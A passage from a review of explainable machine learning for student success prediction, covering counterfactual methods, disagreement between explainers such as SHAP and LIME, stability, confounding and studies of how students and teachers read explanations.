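Deadlines and opening times limit the choice further. Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, built a system that checks whether a student can carry out each plan before the next assessment. It caps total effort, leaves fixed traits unchanged and can check whether the materials will be available. In a test of 200 cases from the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset, a public set of records from a British distance-learning university, every plan passed the basic checks, but 12.5% failed once the system also checked availability. Plans also depended heavily on the particular model, so the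 same student might well get different advice from next term's model. On the paper's stability measure, plans scored 0.656 after small random changes to the student's data, but only 0.228 after the model was retrained.

### DiCE, CEM and MC-LIME

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) deals with the problem of several answers by returning a varied set of them. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, give the quantity it minimizes for a set of k altered records:

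average loss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

Diversity measures how far apart the altered records are. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂. A high λ₂ favours a list whose three options are more quizzes, more active days, and a mixture of both over a list whose options are 12, 13 and 14 quizzes. This gives students a choice, though they still have to compare the options themselves. According to *KTCF* (2026), Afrin, Hamilton and Thevathyan applied DiCE in 2023 to forecasts of whether students would pass or fail a course.

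*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) explains that the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) looks for features that must be present for a forecast to hold, called pertinent positives, and features that must be absent, called pertinent negatives. If a student's forecast is "fail" and enough forum posts would change it, the lack of forum posts is a pertinent negative. The paper converts these feature changes into importance scores between 0 and 1 to compare CEM with other methods. The scores are useful to a researcher, but a student who saw only the score would not know which way to change the feature or by how much.

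MC-LIME (Minimal Counterfactual LIME) starts from attributions. Cohausz (2022), in *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction*, designed it to work as follows:

1. Run LIME and keep the features that make dropping out more likely.
2. Change one of them at a time and run the model again. A yes-or-no feature switches to its other value, a feature with several categories tries each of them, and a count moves one standard deviation towards the average.
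3. If no single change reverses the forecast, try every pair, then every group of three, and so on.

Suppose LIME flags both quizzes and active days for the invented student, with standard deviations of four quizzes and two days. MC-LIME would try eight quizzes, which gives 54, and four active days, which we'll suppose also falls short. It would then try both together, get 56, and stop. It would miss the answer of twelve quizzes because it tries only one step size for each feature.

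Cohausz tested the method on 318 artificial students predicted to drop out by a model. One change was enough to reverse the prediction for 302 of them. In real records from a computer science course at the University of Mannheim, the same was true for 14 of 26 students. For eight students, changing age alone would have reversed the prediction, so Cohausz wants advice to students to include only features they can change.

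### A benchmark on twelve students

*The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models* (Cavus and Kuzilek, 2024) compared the quality of counterfactual methods on one Open University science and technology course. The study included only the 1,108 students who stayed enrolled and submitted every assignment. Its model predicted that 12 of them would fail the last assignment.

They tested three methods, one of them in two versions. WhatIf finds the most similar students who are predicted to pass and returns their records. NICE also starts from a similar student but copies only some of that student's features, and a developer can set it to favour small distance or few changes. MOC searches for records that score well on several criteria at once. The table shows average results, and lower is better in every column.

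| Method | Features changed | Distance from the student | Distance from real records | Miss from the desired forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 8.69 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| NICE, small distance | 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| NICE, few changes | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| MOC | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Cavus and Kuzilek conclude that NICE with few changes is best on every measure. In their own figures, however, WhatIf does better on plausibility, with a perfect score of 0, because it returns real students' records. But WhatIf's list of almost nine changes is too long for anyone to act on. NICE with few changes found a single change that worked each time, though it produced only 19 answers for the 12 students, while MOC produced 191.

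The researchers say they held eight of the 14 features constant, including gender, region and earlier assessment results, which left six free to change. But WhatIf changed 8.69 features on average, so it must have altered some that were supposed to be fixed.

Five of the six free features were counts of clicks on pages such as quizzes and the discussion forum, and the sixth was the number of credits the student was taking. Even the best method could therefore tell a student little more than to click more often. No students or teachers took part in the benchmark, so it can't show whether anyone would find such advice useful. It also used data from only 12 students in one course, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

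### From the forecast to the grade

Cavus and Kuzilek write that an at-risk student can pass by getting better assessment results or clicking more in the forum. But their model shows only that the prediction would change to a pass if those inputs changed. A factor missing from the model's data, such as motivation, may influence both the activity and the grade, which statisticians call confounding.

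In a hypothetical course where quizzes teach nothing, motivated students attempt 16 quizzes on average and get 75, while the others attempt 6 and get 55. A model trained without data on motivation associates each extra quiz with 2 more marks. Its forecasts also work well for next year's students, as long as they behave the same way. But if an unmotivated student does five more quizzes because of a counterfactual explanation, the forecast rises by 10 marks and the grade stays the same.

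Real quizzes probably do teach something, but the model may mix their effect with that of motivation and exaggerate it. It can also hide a real benefit if struggling students practise the most, because it may then associate practice with low grades. Better accuracy doesn't fix this, because a model can predict well from an activity that has no effect. In a Dutch randomised trial, activity predicted grades, but giving students a dashboard did not raise their grades.

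On average, the plans that Le and colleagues generated involved about one kind of action, such as using quiz pages more, yet raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points. A gain that large probably reflects, in large part, the kind of student who uses quiz pages often. Le and colleagues state that their tests do not establish that following a plan would improve results.

In Cohausz's Mannheim data, students who planned to take the exam on the resit date, about two months after lectures ended, were more likely to drop out. Cohausz suggests that these students pay less attention during term or forget the material, and recommends encouraging students to choose the first date. But the data are also consistent with students choosing the later date because they are already behind, in which case an earlier exam could make things worse for them.

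An attribution can mislead even without confounding. Cohausz also built an artificial dataset in which eight of 26 features had no effect on dropping out. SHAP placed seven of those eight among the top ten features for at least one student, while LIME did so with one of the eight. Some of this may result from asking for ten features per student, since a long list can include tiny or accidental contributions. A student could not tell those apart from the real ones.

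Cohausz proposes finding causes by first drawing a diagram of what affects what, based on research and knowledge of the course. A regression then checks the diagram against the data. This recovered most of the true effects in the artificial data, but Cohausz already knew how that data had been made. On real data, a wrong diagram can fit as well as the right one. A randomised trial is more convincing because chance decides who gets the advice, so motivation should be about equal in both groups.

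Some developers have already turned counterfactuals into instructions. *A feedback component that leverages counterfactual explanations for smart learning support* (Günther, Haag and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at the University of Bamberg that searches for changes that would raise a student's predicted exam score, for example from 60 points to 80. Students see instructions, such as to rewatch a lecture or do its quizzes, but neither number. Hiding the prediction avoids discouraging them, but it also hides that the instructions come from a prediction. Günther and colleagues had not yet analysed whether the instructions worked, and set up controlled experiments to find out.

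### Combining SHAP with DiCE

Lu and colleagues propose using attributions and counterfactuals together. They had records of 244 students from four semesters of a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Their model takes up to 42 assessment scores in order and predicts whether the student will get at least a C. With the first 24 scores, it identified 19 of the 24 students in the last of the four semesters who fell short of a C, and wrongly flagged one of the 43 who didn't.

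For each student at risk, the researchers would run a version of SHAP suited to neural networks to see which scores drive the forecast, and DiCE to see which scores would have to change to reverse it. The instructor then concentrates on any assessments that appear in both lists. If there are none, the instructor chooses one list and can check it against the assessments that matter most across the whole class. Both methods generally ranked early homework highly, especially homework 1 to 4 and 6. But their rankings diverged as the semester went on, and by the end almost no assessment had the same position in both.

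Lu and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as a reason for more confidence that an assessment is important, but "not as evidence of causal validity". Both methods explain the same model, trained on the same records, so if motivation distorted what the model learned, both explanations can repeat the error. Both may show homework 2 as important when it is only an early sign of which students are keeping up.

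Their proposal also uses a loose definition of an actionable feature. The model uses only scores that a student has already received, so DiCE may show that a better mark on homework 2 would have changed the forecast. The student can't change that mark unless the course allows resubmission. An instructor can suggest revising the topic, but this assumes that the low mark reflects a gap in understanding that still matters for the rest of the course. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether instructors who use the explanations this way improve students' results.

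## Do explainers agree on the same student?

Lu and colleagues found a growing gap between SHAP and DiCE, but they compared only those two explainers on one course. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, had already applied five explainers to neural networks in five online courses. They found that the choice of explainer affected the explanations more than the choice of course.

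### Five explainers on five courses

The courses ran at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne between 2013 and 2015. Two were editions of a signal processing course, and the others covered mapping, African cities and microcontrollers. Many people leave such courses after watching a few videos, so Swamy and colleagues first removed everyone who, judging by their marks in the first two weeks, was more than 99% likely to fail. This left 19,805 of 75,992 students.

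The researchers calculated 42 features of each student's online behaviour for each week. Twenty-two described how the student watched videos, 13 described engagement, such as the number of sessions, four described keeping up with the schedule, and three described regularity. A ten-week course therefore gives an explainer 420 numbers to rank. A separate neural network for each course predicted who would pass. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passing and on failing students, was above 90% on every course.

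The counterfactual methods needed about half an hour per student, so the comparison used 100 students from each course, 50 who passed and 50 who failed. Swamy and colleagues picked them at even intervals along the predicted probabilities, so the sample included confident mistakes and doubtful cases as well as easy ones. They then ran LIME, KernelSHAP, DiCE, CEM and PermutationSHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP by going through orderings of the features forwards and backwards. To compare the outputs, they converted each into importance scores between 0 and 1 and dropped the signs. The experiment therefore can't show whether two explainers agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the forecast.

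Spearman's rank correlation compared the order of the features, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The Jensen–Shannon distance compared the sizes of the scores, where 0 means a perfect match. Principal component analysis reduced each list of scores to two coordinates, so that similar explanations sit close together on a plot. The points clustered by explainer rather than by course.

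| Explainer | Important features in the first signal processing course | Position across the five courses |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP | Spread fairly evenly over features and weeks | Almost the same as each other |
| DiCE | Also spread fairly evenly | Close to the SHAP methods |
| CEM | Includes the first weeks and clicks on quizzes | Further away |
| LIME | A few features, mostly about videos, all in the second half | Furthest from all the others |

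In the first signal processing course, the five top-five lists contained 13 different features in total, on a possible range from 5 (full agreement) to 25 (no overlap). The lists ranked features by their average scores across 100 students, so lists for a single student may well differ more.

The two SHAP methods estimate the same quantity, so their agreement shows that the software works but isn't independent support for SHAP. Swamy and colleagues attribute LIME's distance to its short lists of important features. A developer can change the length of these lists, so some of the gap reflects how LIME was configured.

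They also looked for a way to tell which explainer was right. The instructor of the signal processing course supplied a map of which weeks build on which, and new models predicted whether a student would do better than average on the assignments of weeks 5 and 9. Week 5 depends on weeks 3 and 4, and LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave weight to some activity in week 4. Week 9 depends on weeks 5 and 6, a link that PermutationSHAP and CEM identified in part and LIME did not identify. But the map describes what students need to know, and the model may have predicted week 9 results from recent clicks instead, in which case LIME's explanation was the accurate one.

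### Two lists for one student

High average agreement can hide complete disagreement about the features a student would see. In 2024, Hsu and Lu, in *Explore the Explanation and Consistency of Explainable AI*, applied SHAP and LIME to forecasts for 467 programming students. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

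Kendall's tau between the SHAP and LIME rankings of 93 features averaged 0.623, which Hsu and Lu call moderate to strong. This means that the two methods put about 81% of the 4,278 pairs of features in the same order. Yet in the one ranking the paper prints, SHAP and LIME share none of their top five features.

One student in the dataset had a predicted risk of about 66%. The SHAP chart attributes this mainly to adding memos and to two answers on a questionnaire about self-regulated learning. The LIME chart for the same forecast highlights clicks on links, jumps from search results and a different questionnaire answer. Both charts were calculated correctly, but the student would see only one, depending on which software the developer had installed. The student would probably change different habits depending on the chart, and would check different records if they wanted to dispute the forecast.

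### The reply that the questions differ

Lu and colleagues think SHAP gives a diagnosis and DiCE a prescription, so they don't regard such conflicts as errors. The invented student from earlier sections fits this account. Quizzes have the largest SHAP value, but a better prior grade is the smallest change that reaches the pass mark, and both answers are correct.

Swamy and colleagues found that explainers designed to answer similar questions did not produce similar results, contrary to what they expected. DiCE was closer to SHAP than to CEM, even though DiCE and CEM both look for counterfactual changes. LIME was the furthest from SHAP, though both produce attributions. Differences in the questions therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, and some must come from settings and the conversion into importance scores.

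The reply can be made stronger for LIME and SHAP. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022, later revised) cites follow-up work showing that the common attribution methods all fit a simple model to the complicated one, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. A specialist can therefore understand why the methods conflict, but a student sees only a heading such as "main reasons for your forecast", which is the same for every method. The reply works only if the screen also states the question being answered, for example "compared with the average student" or "the smallest change that would reverse the forecast". The reply also doesn't justify a single explainer changing its answer for no good reason.

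### Stability over time, retraining and noise

Lu and colleagues compared each explainer's early rankings with its rankings at the end of the semester. After 20 of the 42 assessments, about ten of those 20 were in a student's final top 20, for both SHAP and DiCE. A random ranking would put 9.5 there, although the paper treats the rise in this measure as a sign that the rankings settle down. Kendall's tau, a more informative measure, levelled off at around 0.4 for SHAP and stayed a little above 0.6 for DiCE, so DiCE kept its order better. Some movement is reasonable, because new marks change the forecast as well as its explanation. Agreement between the two explainers fell over the semester, to a tau of about 0.2.

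According to Lu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Tiukhova and others used SHAP rankings to find predictors of student success that stay stable over several academic years. The study used no other explainer, so those predictors might not be stable under LIME.

The strongest figures for stability come from *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026). Its models predict whether a student will get the next exercise right, not a grade, using 13 features and up to 2.6 million answers from the ASSISTments practice platform. The overall SHAP ranking hardly changed across different parts of the data, random seeds and the two versions of TreeSHAP, with rank correlations between 0.989 and 1.000. But this ranking is averaged over a huge number of answers, so it can stay the same while the explanations for individual students change. Padi and colleagues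 present their student examples only as illustrations.

They also tested fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model relies on, by removing the features SHAP ranked highest and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed features at random. But two simpler importance measures did about as well as SHAP, so this test gives no reason to prefer SHAP for finding the features that matter overall.

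For simple models, the direction of an effect seems fairly robust too. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refitted linear models on 100 random selections of 80% of the data. In the Open University dataset, none of the ten largest coefficients changed sign. In a smaller set of school records, two of the ten did, one in 3% of the refits and the other in 4%. This is a mild test because any two selections share about 80% of their students, whereas a new cohort would have none of the same students.

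Individual explanations look more fragile. Retraining greatly changed the counterfactual plans that Le and colleagues generated. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pawlicki, which found that missing values and random noise, both common in activity logs, alter SHAP explanations.

An explanation can be stable and still be wrong. The older ASSISTments file has several rows for any question that tests more than one skill, each with the same right-or-wrong label. A feature that summarized a student's last ten answers could therefore include the answer the model was supposed to predict. When Padi and colleagues removed the duplicates, the model became less accurate and the explanation results changed order. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) reports a subtler case in a model of student burnout and depression. Anxiety ranked first and satisfaction with health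 second in all five groups of students. The paper attributes this stability to overlap between the anxiety and depression questionnaires (their correlation is 0.72) rather than to a general pattern of risk. The same mistake is easy to make with grade models whose features include marks that count towards the final grade.

### How practitioners choose

Someone has to choose which explanation students see. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies, and 21 said they often encountered explanations that disagreed. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. A student would mostly notice the same things.

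In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a criminal-risk model, chosen because they conflicted. They favored KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and Gradient times Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Many of the other reasons were that LIME or SHAP suits data in tables.

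The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of respondents resolve conflicts by ad hoc rules or don't know how to, is based on 14 people who met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and two proposed measuring fidelity. This evidence doesn't come from education, but choosing an explainer by intuition would be a particular problem there. A developer who believes weak students are lazy would tend to keep the explainer that ranks low activity first, and students would then receive the developer's opinion as a finding.

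Measuring fidelity is a better idea, but it doesn't settle the matter either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared metrics meant to identify the most faithful explanation of a prediction and found that they disagree with one another too.

### Keeping only the shared features

Lu and colleagues propose directing help to the assessments that SHAP and DiCE both pick out. This gives more confidence in each assessment chosen but covers fewer of them. DiCE tends to omit assessments that predict the outcome but aren't part of a small change that would reverse it, so the procedure leaves these out even if SHAP ranks them first. The top-five lists that Hsu and Lu print have no items in common, so the procedure would select nothing from them.

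A single shared assessment is also weak evidence that two explainers agree. If each explainer picked five of the first 24 scores at random, their lists would still share at least one score 73% of the time. When the lists don't overlap, the instructor can check one of them against the ranking for the whole class, but that ranking is a poor guide to individual students. For DiCE, only about one assessment in 42 held the same position in a student's ranking as in the class ranking, the same rate that random shuffling would produce.

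Swamy and colleagues suggest combining several explainers, weighted by expert judgement. The weights would matter, because a simple vote among their five methods would count SHAP twice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model partly to make explainers agree. This may reduce accuracy, because the model is no longer trained for accuracy alone. Agreement is then also weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because the model was trained to produce it.

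### Models that need no explainer

A developer can avoid the conflict by using a model whose workings can be inspected. How much accuracy is lost varies by course. Swamy and colleagues report that their neural networks had a balanced accuracy 26.8% higher on average than traditional methods. For the programming students, by contrast, logistic regression and a decision tree both reached 84.6% accuracy, although a model that flagged nobody would have scored about 75%. Padi and colleagues found almost no difference between boosted trees and neural networks when both had the same information. Boosted trees are not transparent either, but the result suggests that better features may matter more than a more complicated model.

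*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* describes a compromise called InterpretCC. In its simpler form, called feature gating, one neural network selects a few features for each student and another uses only those to make the forecast. On data from online courses, it used about 10% of the 45 features. A second form sorts the features into groups, such as effort or regularity, and gives each group its own small network and a weight.

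*Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) compares InterpretCC with an ordinary neural network and two older transparent designs, NAM and SENN. NAM adds up a separate score for each feature, and SENN learns its explanation together with its prediction. The models used data from the first 40% of each course. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

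| Course | Ordinary network | NAM | SENN | InterpretCC, gating | InterpretCC, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.8 | 85.2 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Mapping | 73.0 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Water treatment | 73.9 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| African cities | 74.9 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 72.1 |

Feature gating did significantly better than the ordinary network on two courses and about the same on the others, so on this evidence a transparent model need not be less accurate. The figures for groups look better than they should because they show the best of three grouping schemes on each course. InterpretCC was less accurate on a set of breast cancer records, where gating scored 78.2% against 89.7% for the ordinary network.

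The model's explanations are faithful in a limited sense. The forecasting network can't use a feature that the selector has switched off, so the list of features in use is exact. But the selector is itself a black box, so nobody can tell why it chose five features for one student and a different five for another. The thesis defends this by arguing that people can act on knowing which features the model used, but not on knowing why it selected them.

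No student had to read an explanation in any of these computational tests. One of the 42 features in the five-course comparison measures how regular a student's hours are, using the entropy of a histogram of activity. Even if every explainer agreed that this feature lowered a forecast, and a transparent model confirmed it, the student might not know what the feature meant or whether keeping different hours would help.

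## What students and staff understand when shown an explanation

Many evaluations of explanations don't involve users. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite a 2023 count in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method included any user evaluation. Other studies do involve users but mostly ask whether they like the explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for instance, had ten novices and ten experts work with three kinds of explanation, including KernelSHAP. Its stated goals were to measure the interface's usability and people's satisfaction with the explanations. Nagy and Molontay did test comprehension in a survey about their Budapest dropout model.

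### Reading the Budapest charts

The survey included 42 students, some still at school, and 10 university decision-makers. Both groups saw SHAP explanations of individual forecasts as force plots and bar plots. A force plot lines up the features end to end along one scale. Red features push the forecast up from the base value, blue ones push it down, and the forecast appears in bold. A bar plot shows each feature in its own row with its SHAP value. Participants answered test questions about the charts, rated them from 1 to 5 and could add comments.

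| | Students | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to test questions | 89% | 95% |
| Easy to interpret | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Useful | 4.02 | 3.60 |
| Appealing | 4.21 | 4.30 |
| Bar plot easier than force plot | 3.95 | 4.30 |

The decision-makers answered more questions correctly but found the charts harder, so ratings of ease are a poor substitute for a test. But there were only ten decision-makers, so two of them answering 3 instead of 5 would be enough to produce the gap in ease. Both groups rated the charts' appearance higher than their ease or usefulness.

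The decision-makers also rated two kinds of chart that describe the model's behaviour across all students. After reading the comments, Nagy and Molontay suggested a waterfall plot as a compromise between the force plot and the bar plot, but nobody in the survey rated one.

| Chart | What it shows | How readers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | One student's features pushing the forecast up or down | Forecast easy to see, but some labels don't fit when there are many features |
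| Bar plot | One student's SHAP values, one per row | Easier to read, with exact numbers, but no forecast |
| Waterfall plot | The same rows as steps from the base value to the forecast | Not rated |
| Summary plot | Every student as a dot in each feature's row, coloured by the feature's value | Hardest, at 2.4 for ease |
| Interaction plot | The forecast for each combination of two features, as a contour map | Easiest, at 4.2 for ease |

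One decision-maker struggled to take in the summary plot's colours, spread of dots, row order and scale all at once. Another thought that neither teachers nor decision-makers would have time to work out the summary plot or the force plot. The interaction plot probably did well because it covers a simpler question. It shows that the predicted chance of graduating rises with the maths score, which a single student's SHAP chart doesn't show. But the interaction plot describes the model in general and doesn't explain any individual student's forecast.

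The colours caused the most avoidable confusion. Several people in both groups objected that red usually means something bad, but here it marked features that raised the chance of graduating. One student had to read the instructions several times to be sure what the chart meant. A student who doesn't reread them could conclude that their best exam result puts them at risk. The same colours would have caused less trouble if the model had forecast the risk of dropping out, because red would then have marked features that raised that risk. One student suggested green for good and red for bad. Nagy and Molontay prefer orange and blue, because orange has no fixed meaning and many colour-blind people can't tell red from green.

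Participants also wanted help before they saw the chart. A student asked for "an example situation with a detailed explanation", and a decision-maker asked for much the same thing. Adding one would take a developer very little work. The requests suggest that some of those who answered correctly had to work out the format for themselves.

### From the chart to the forecast

A score of 89% shows that most students could read the charts, but not that they understood the forecasts. One of the four example students had a forecast of 67%, which students could read correctly off the force plot. But Nagy and Molontay found that fewer students usually graduate than their model predicts. They corrected the probabilities in a separate analysis, but the example charts show the uncorrected ones. A student could therefore read the chart correctly and still overestimate the example student's chance of graduating.

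One student understood the layout of the plots but mistook a list of attributions for a list of things to work on. The student wrote that the force plot is better for seeing how much at risk someone is, and the bar plot for seeing what that person needs to improve. But students can't change any feature of the Budapest model once they have started the degree.

Iris Howley's group at Williams College asked what people who understand an algorithm know about it. *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, by Yeh, Cowit and Howley, studied Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT), which estimates whether a student has mastered a skill. BKT is simpler than most grade models because it uses only four probabilities: that the student already knows the skill, learns it during a practice step, guesses right without knowing it, or slips and answers wrong despite knowing it.

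Suppose these are 40%, 10%, 20% and 10%. A right answer can come from a student who knows the skill and doesn't slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or from one who doesn't know it and guesses (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). After a right answer, the chance that the student knows the skill is 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%. Adding the chance that the student learned it during that step raises this to 77.5%. After a wrong answer, the same calculation gives about 17%.

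Seven undergraduates who had already studied BKT talked aloud as they worked through ten problems about imaginary students. One was Amari, a confident debater who gets flustered in vocabulary tests and mixes up words. The undergraduates had to suggest suitable starting probabilities for Amari and give their reasons. From these sessions, Yeh and colleagues identified 19 pieces of knowledge in four groups:

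- **Starting values:** turning facts about a student into reasonable probabilities.
- **Changes:** deciding whether new information should raise or lower each one.
- **Judging the estimate:** deciding whether it is high enough for the purpose, since space travel demands more certainty than a school course.
- **Limits:** spotting relevant facts that the algorithm ignores, such as forgetting over the summer or how long an answer took.

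Yeh and colleagues warn that the 19 items may not carry over directly to other algorithms, but most have obvious counterparts in a grade forecast. The invented student with a forecast of 52 needs to know whether a good quiz result would raise or lower it, how large the typical error is, and what the activity log leaves out. A SHAP chart helps a little with the first of these but doesn't help with the other two.

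The group then built an interactive lesson on BKT, in which users learn finger-spelled words in American Sign Language while watching the algorithm's estimates change. The lesson ends with four modules on the algorithm's limitations. In an experiment, some students got these modules, others got a short text with pictures covering the same limitations, and the rest got neither. Yeh and colleagues recruited 197 undergraduates and analysed data from 64, after excluding those who didn't finish properly and a few with unusual completion times or repeat attempts.

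On questions about BKT's limits, students averaged 94% with the modules, 92% with the short text and 88% with neither. The group with neither did significantly worse once the analysis accounted for how well students understood the rest of the algorithm. Telling students about the limits therefore teaches them something, and a short text may do so nearly as well as a set of activities. The difference is small, though, and even the group with neither took the rest of the lesson. No group saw only BKT's output, as most dashboard users would, so the experiment can't show how much the whole lesson added. Students who read the short text also trusted BKT less than either of the other groups did, although the modules taught the same limits.

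*A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability* (2026) likewise treats an explanation as teaching, which should be judged by whether the learner understands it. Its only trial is a small exploratory case study of a tool for reflective writing. The approach makes sense for a system that students use every week, but they seem less likely to work through a lesson on boosted trees before looking at a single forecast.

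### Teachers and a deliberately wrong explanation

Teachers might judge explanations better than students do, because they know what helps people pass. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this through interviews with 26 university teachers of technical subjects. The results cover 21 of them, because the first five interviews were pilots.

Ten of the teachers compared a programming course taught in a flipped classroom, where students watch lectures before class, with an online version. The other eleven compared an online course in numerical analysis with one in mapping. All the teachers first ranked the features they expected to separate students who pass from students who fail. They then saw three unnamed explanations of a model that predicted who would pass, and chose the one they trusted most. One came from SHAP and one from LIME. The third was a contrastive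 explanation that the researchers deliberately made wrong by switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing.

| Course | Trusted SHAP | Trusted LIME | Trusted the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Mapping | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 expected from random picking. Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses, compared with about seven expected at random. A chart of attributions doesn't show whether the attributions are correct, and the teachers had three such charts and no data to check them against, so these results weren't due to carelessness.

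Swamy and colleagues think teachers trusted whichever explanation fitted what they already believed. This is plausible, but their data support it only weakly, because the features a teacher had ranked at the start agreed with the chosen explanation in about 26% of cases.

Eighteen of the 21 teachers could nevertheless suggest at least one improvement to a course after seeing the features whose importance differed most between the two courses. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are useful for course design, but a person can get an idea from an explanation without understanding it. In the comparison of numerical analysis and mapping, the time students spent per correct quiz answer appeared as a sign of failure near the end of the course. Teachers often reasoned that quiz questions were taking longer because they suddenly became too complex, and proposed easier warm-up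 questions. That may well be right, but it was the teachers' own theory, since the feature's importance doesn't show that answers were getting slower or why they would be.

The teachers also wanted finer detail, including how a feature's importance depended on its value, and information about students' backgrounds and earlier knowledge. Many struggled with the lack of causal statements. The researchers could tell them that time spent watching videos mattered to the prediction, but not that watching more videos helps students pass. The explanations were averages over a whole course, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that explaining predictions for individual students might work better. The teachers had technical training and came from the researchers' own networks, so other teachers might find the charts even harder to understand.

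### An instructor who spotted something odd

In *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*, Duan, Bo and colleagues describe how one instructor examined explanations for a familiar course. Their models predicted the final exam scores of 131 students in an autumn 2021 programming course from earlier exam scores, lab scores, lab attendance, and the scores and time for online exercises.

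In three of the four models, high exercise scores lowered the forecast. In one of these, full marks on the exercises took 2.19 points off one student's forecast, while a lower exercise score added 1.32 to a classmate's. The instructor was puzzled and worried that showing students a lower forecast alongside a higher exercise score could harm them. According to Duan and colleagues, the instructor could not accept that exercise scores hurt exam performance. A negative SHAP value describes only how a score affected the model's forecast, so even a teacher who read the signs correctly seems to have taken it as a claim about what causes exam results.

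The instructor's doubts led to a check of the data. Students who scored 51 to 60 in the final exam had averaged 380 points on the exercises, almost the same as the 382 points of those who scored 91 to 100. The weaker students had taken much longer, averaging 446 minutes against 295. Exercise points were therefore of little use for predicting who would do well in the exam, at least without the time taken.

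The researchers and the instructor replaced the two features with one, exercise points per minute. High values of this feature raised the forecast in all four models. Average error fell in three of them, most clearly in the model described above, where it dropped from 8.37 to 7.50 points. The instructor found the new explanations more intuitive and trusted the forecasts more.

The new feature could be worse for students, however. A student who spends twice as long on the exercises to make sure they understand them halves their points per minute, which lowers their forecast. An explanation that fits an instructor's idea of how learning works can therefore still encourage students to rush. Nobody showed these explanations to students, so it is unknown whether they would interpret them that way.

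A larger study also suggests a preference for explanations in terms of the subject. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*, published in 2025, had 41 working chemistry teachers judge several types of explanation for a system's recommendations. They understood explanations based on knowledge of chemistry better than those based on patterns in data. For a grade forecast, an explanation of the first type might be "still makes mistakes when balancing equations", and one of the second type "quiz 3: −2.1".

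Teachers' understanding of the explanations, trust in the system and acceptance of its recommendations were positively correlated. Understanding may lead to trust, but teachers who already trust a system may also be more likely to find its explanations clear. Teachers' views on teaching and the prospect of a lighter workload also affected whether they accepted the recommendations, so a clearer explanation won't persuade every teacher.

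### Putting an adviser between the student and the model

Some designers avoid asking students to interpret a forecast alone. In 2021, researchers in Flanders tested two dashboards for advising people who were about to enter university. Each dashboard forecast a student's success, explained how the student's features affected the forecast, and let users change those features to see how the forecast responded. In tests with 13 people, the explanation and simulation together helped users compare the model with their own ideas about what makes students succeed. The comparison influenced how much users trusted the model and sometimes challenged their ideas. The study was exploratory, and it provides better evidence of how people use such a tool than of how much they understand.

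The simulation lets users change a feature and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. However, a realistic slider may make it more tempting to mistake a higher predicted grade for a higher actual grade.

Advisers seem to want more detail than a simple rule can give. In a second evaluation, *Do student advisors prefer explanations using local linear approximations (LIME) or rules* (2021), advisers compared LIME with LORE, which explains a prediction with a rule. For example, a rule might state that students with a maths score below 60 and few hours of maths at school are likely to fail. The advisers preferred LIME because it was more nuanced, but their preference doesn't show which method led to fewer mistakes. Students may prefer the rule because they see only one forecast rather than hundreds.

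*AdVizor* (Weagant, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built for a Canadian university, that forecasts whether a student will still be enrolled after the coming semester. An adviser enters the courses the student plans to take, and the system generates many possible sets of grades. It shows these sets instead of attributions, each as a dot placed according to the predicted chance that a student with those grades will stay. The adviser can select a group of dots to see the grades they represent.

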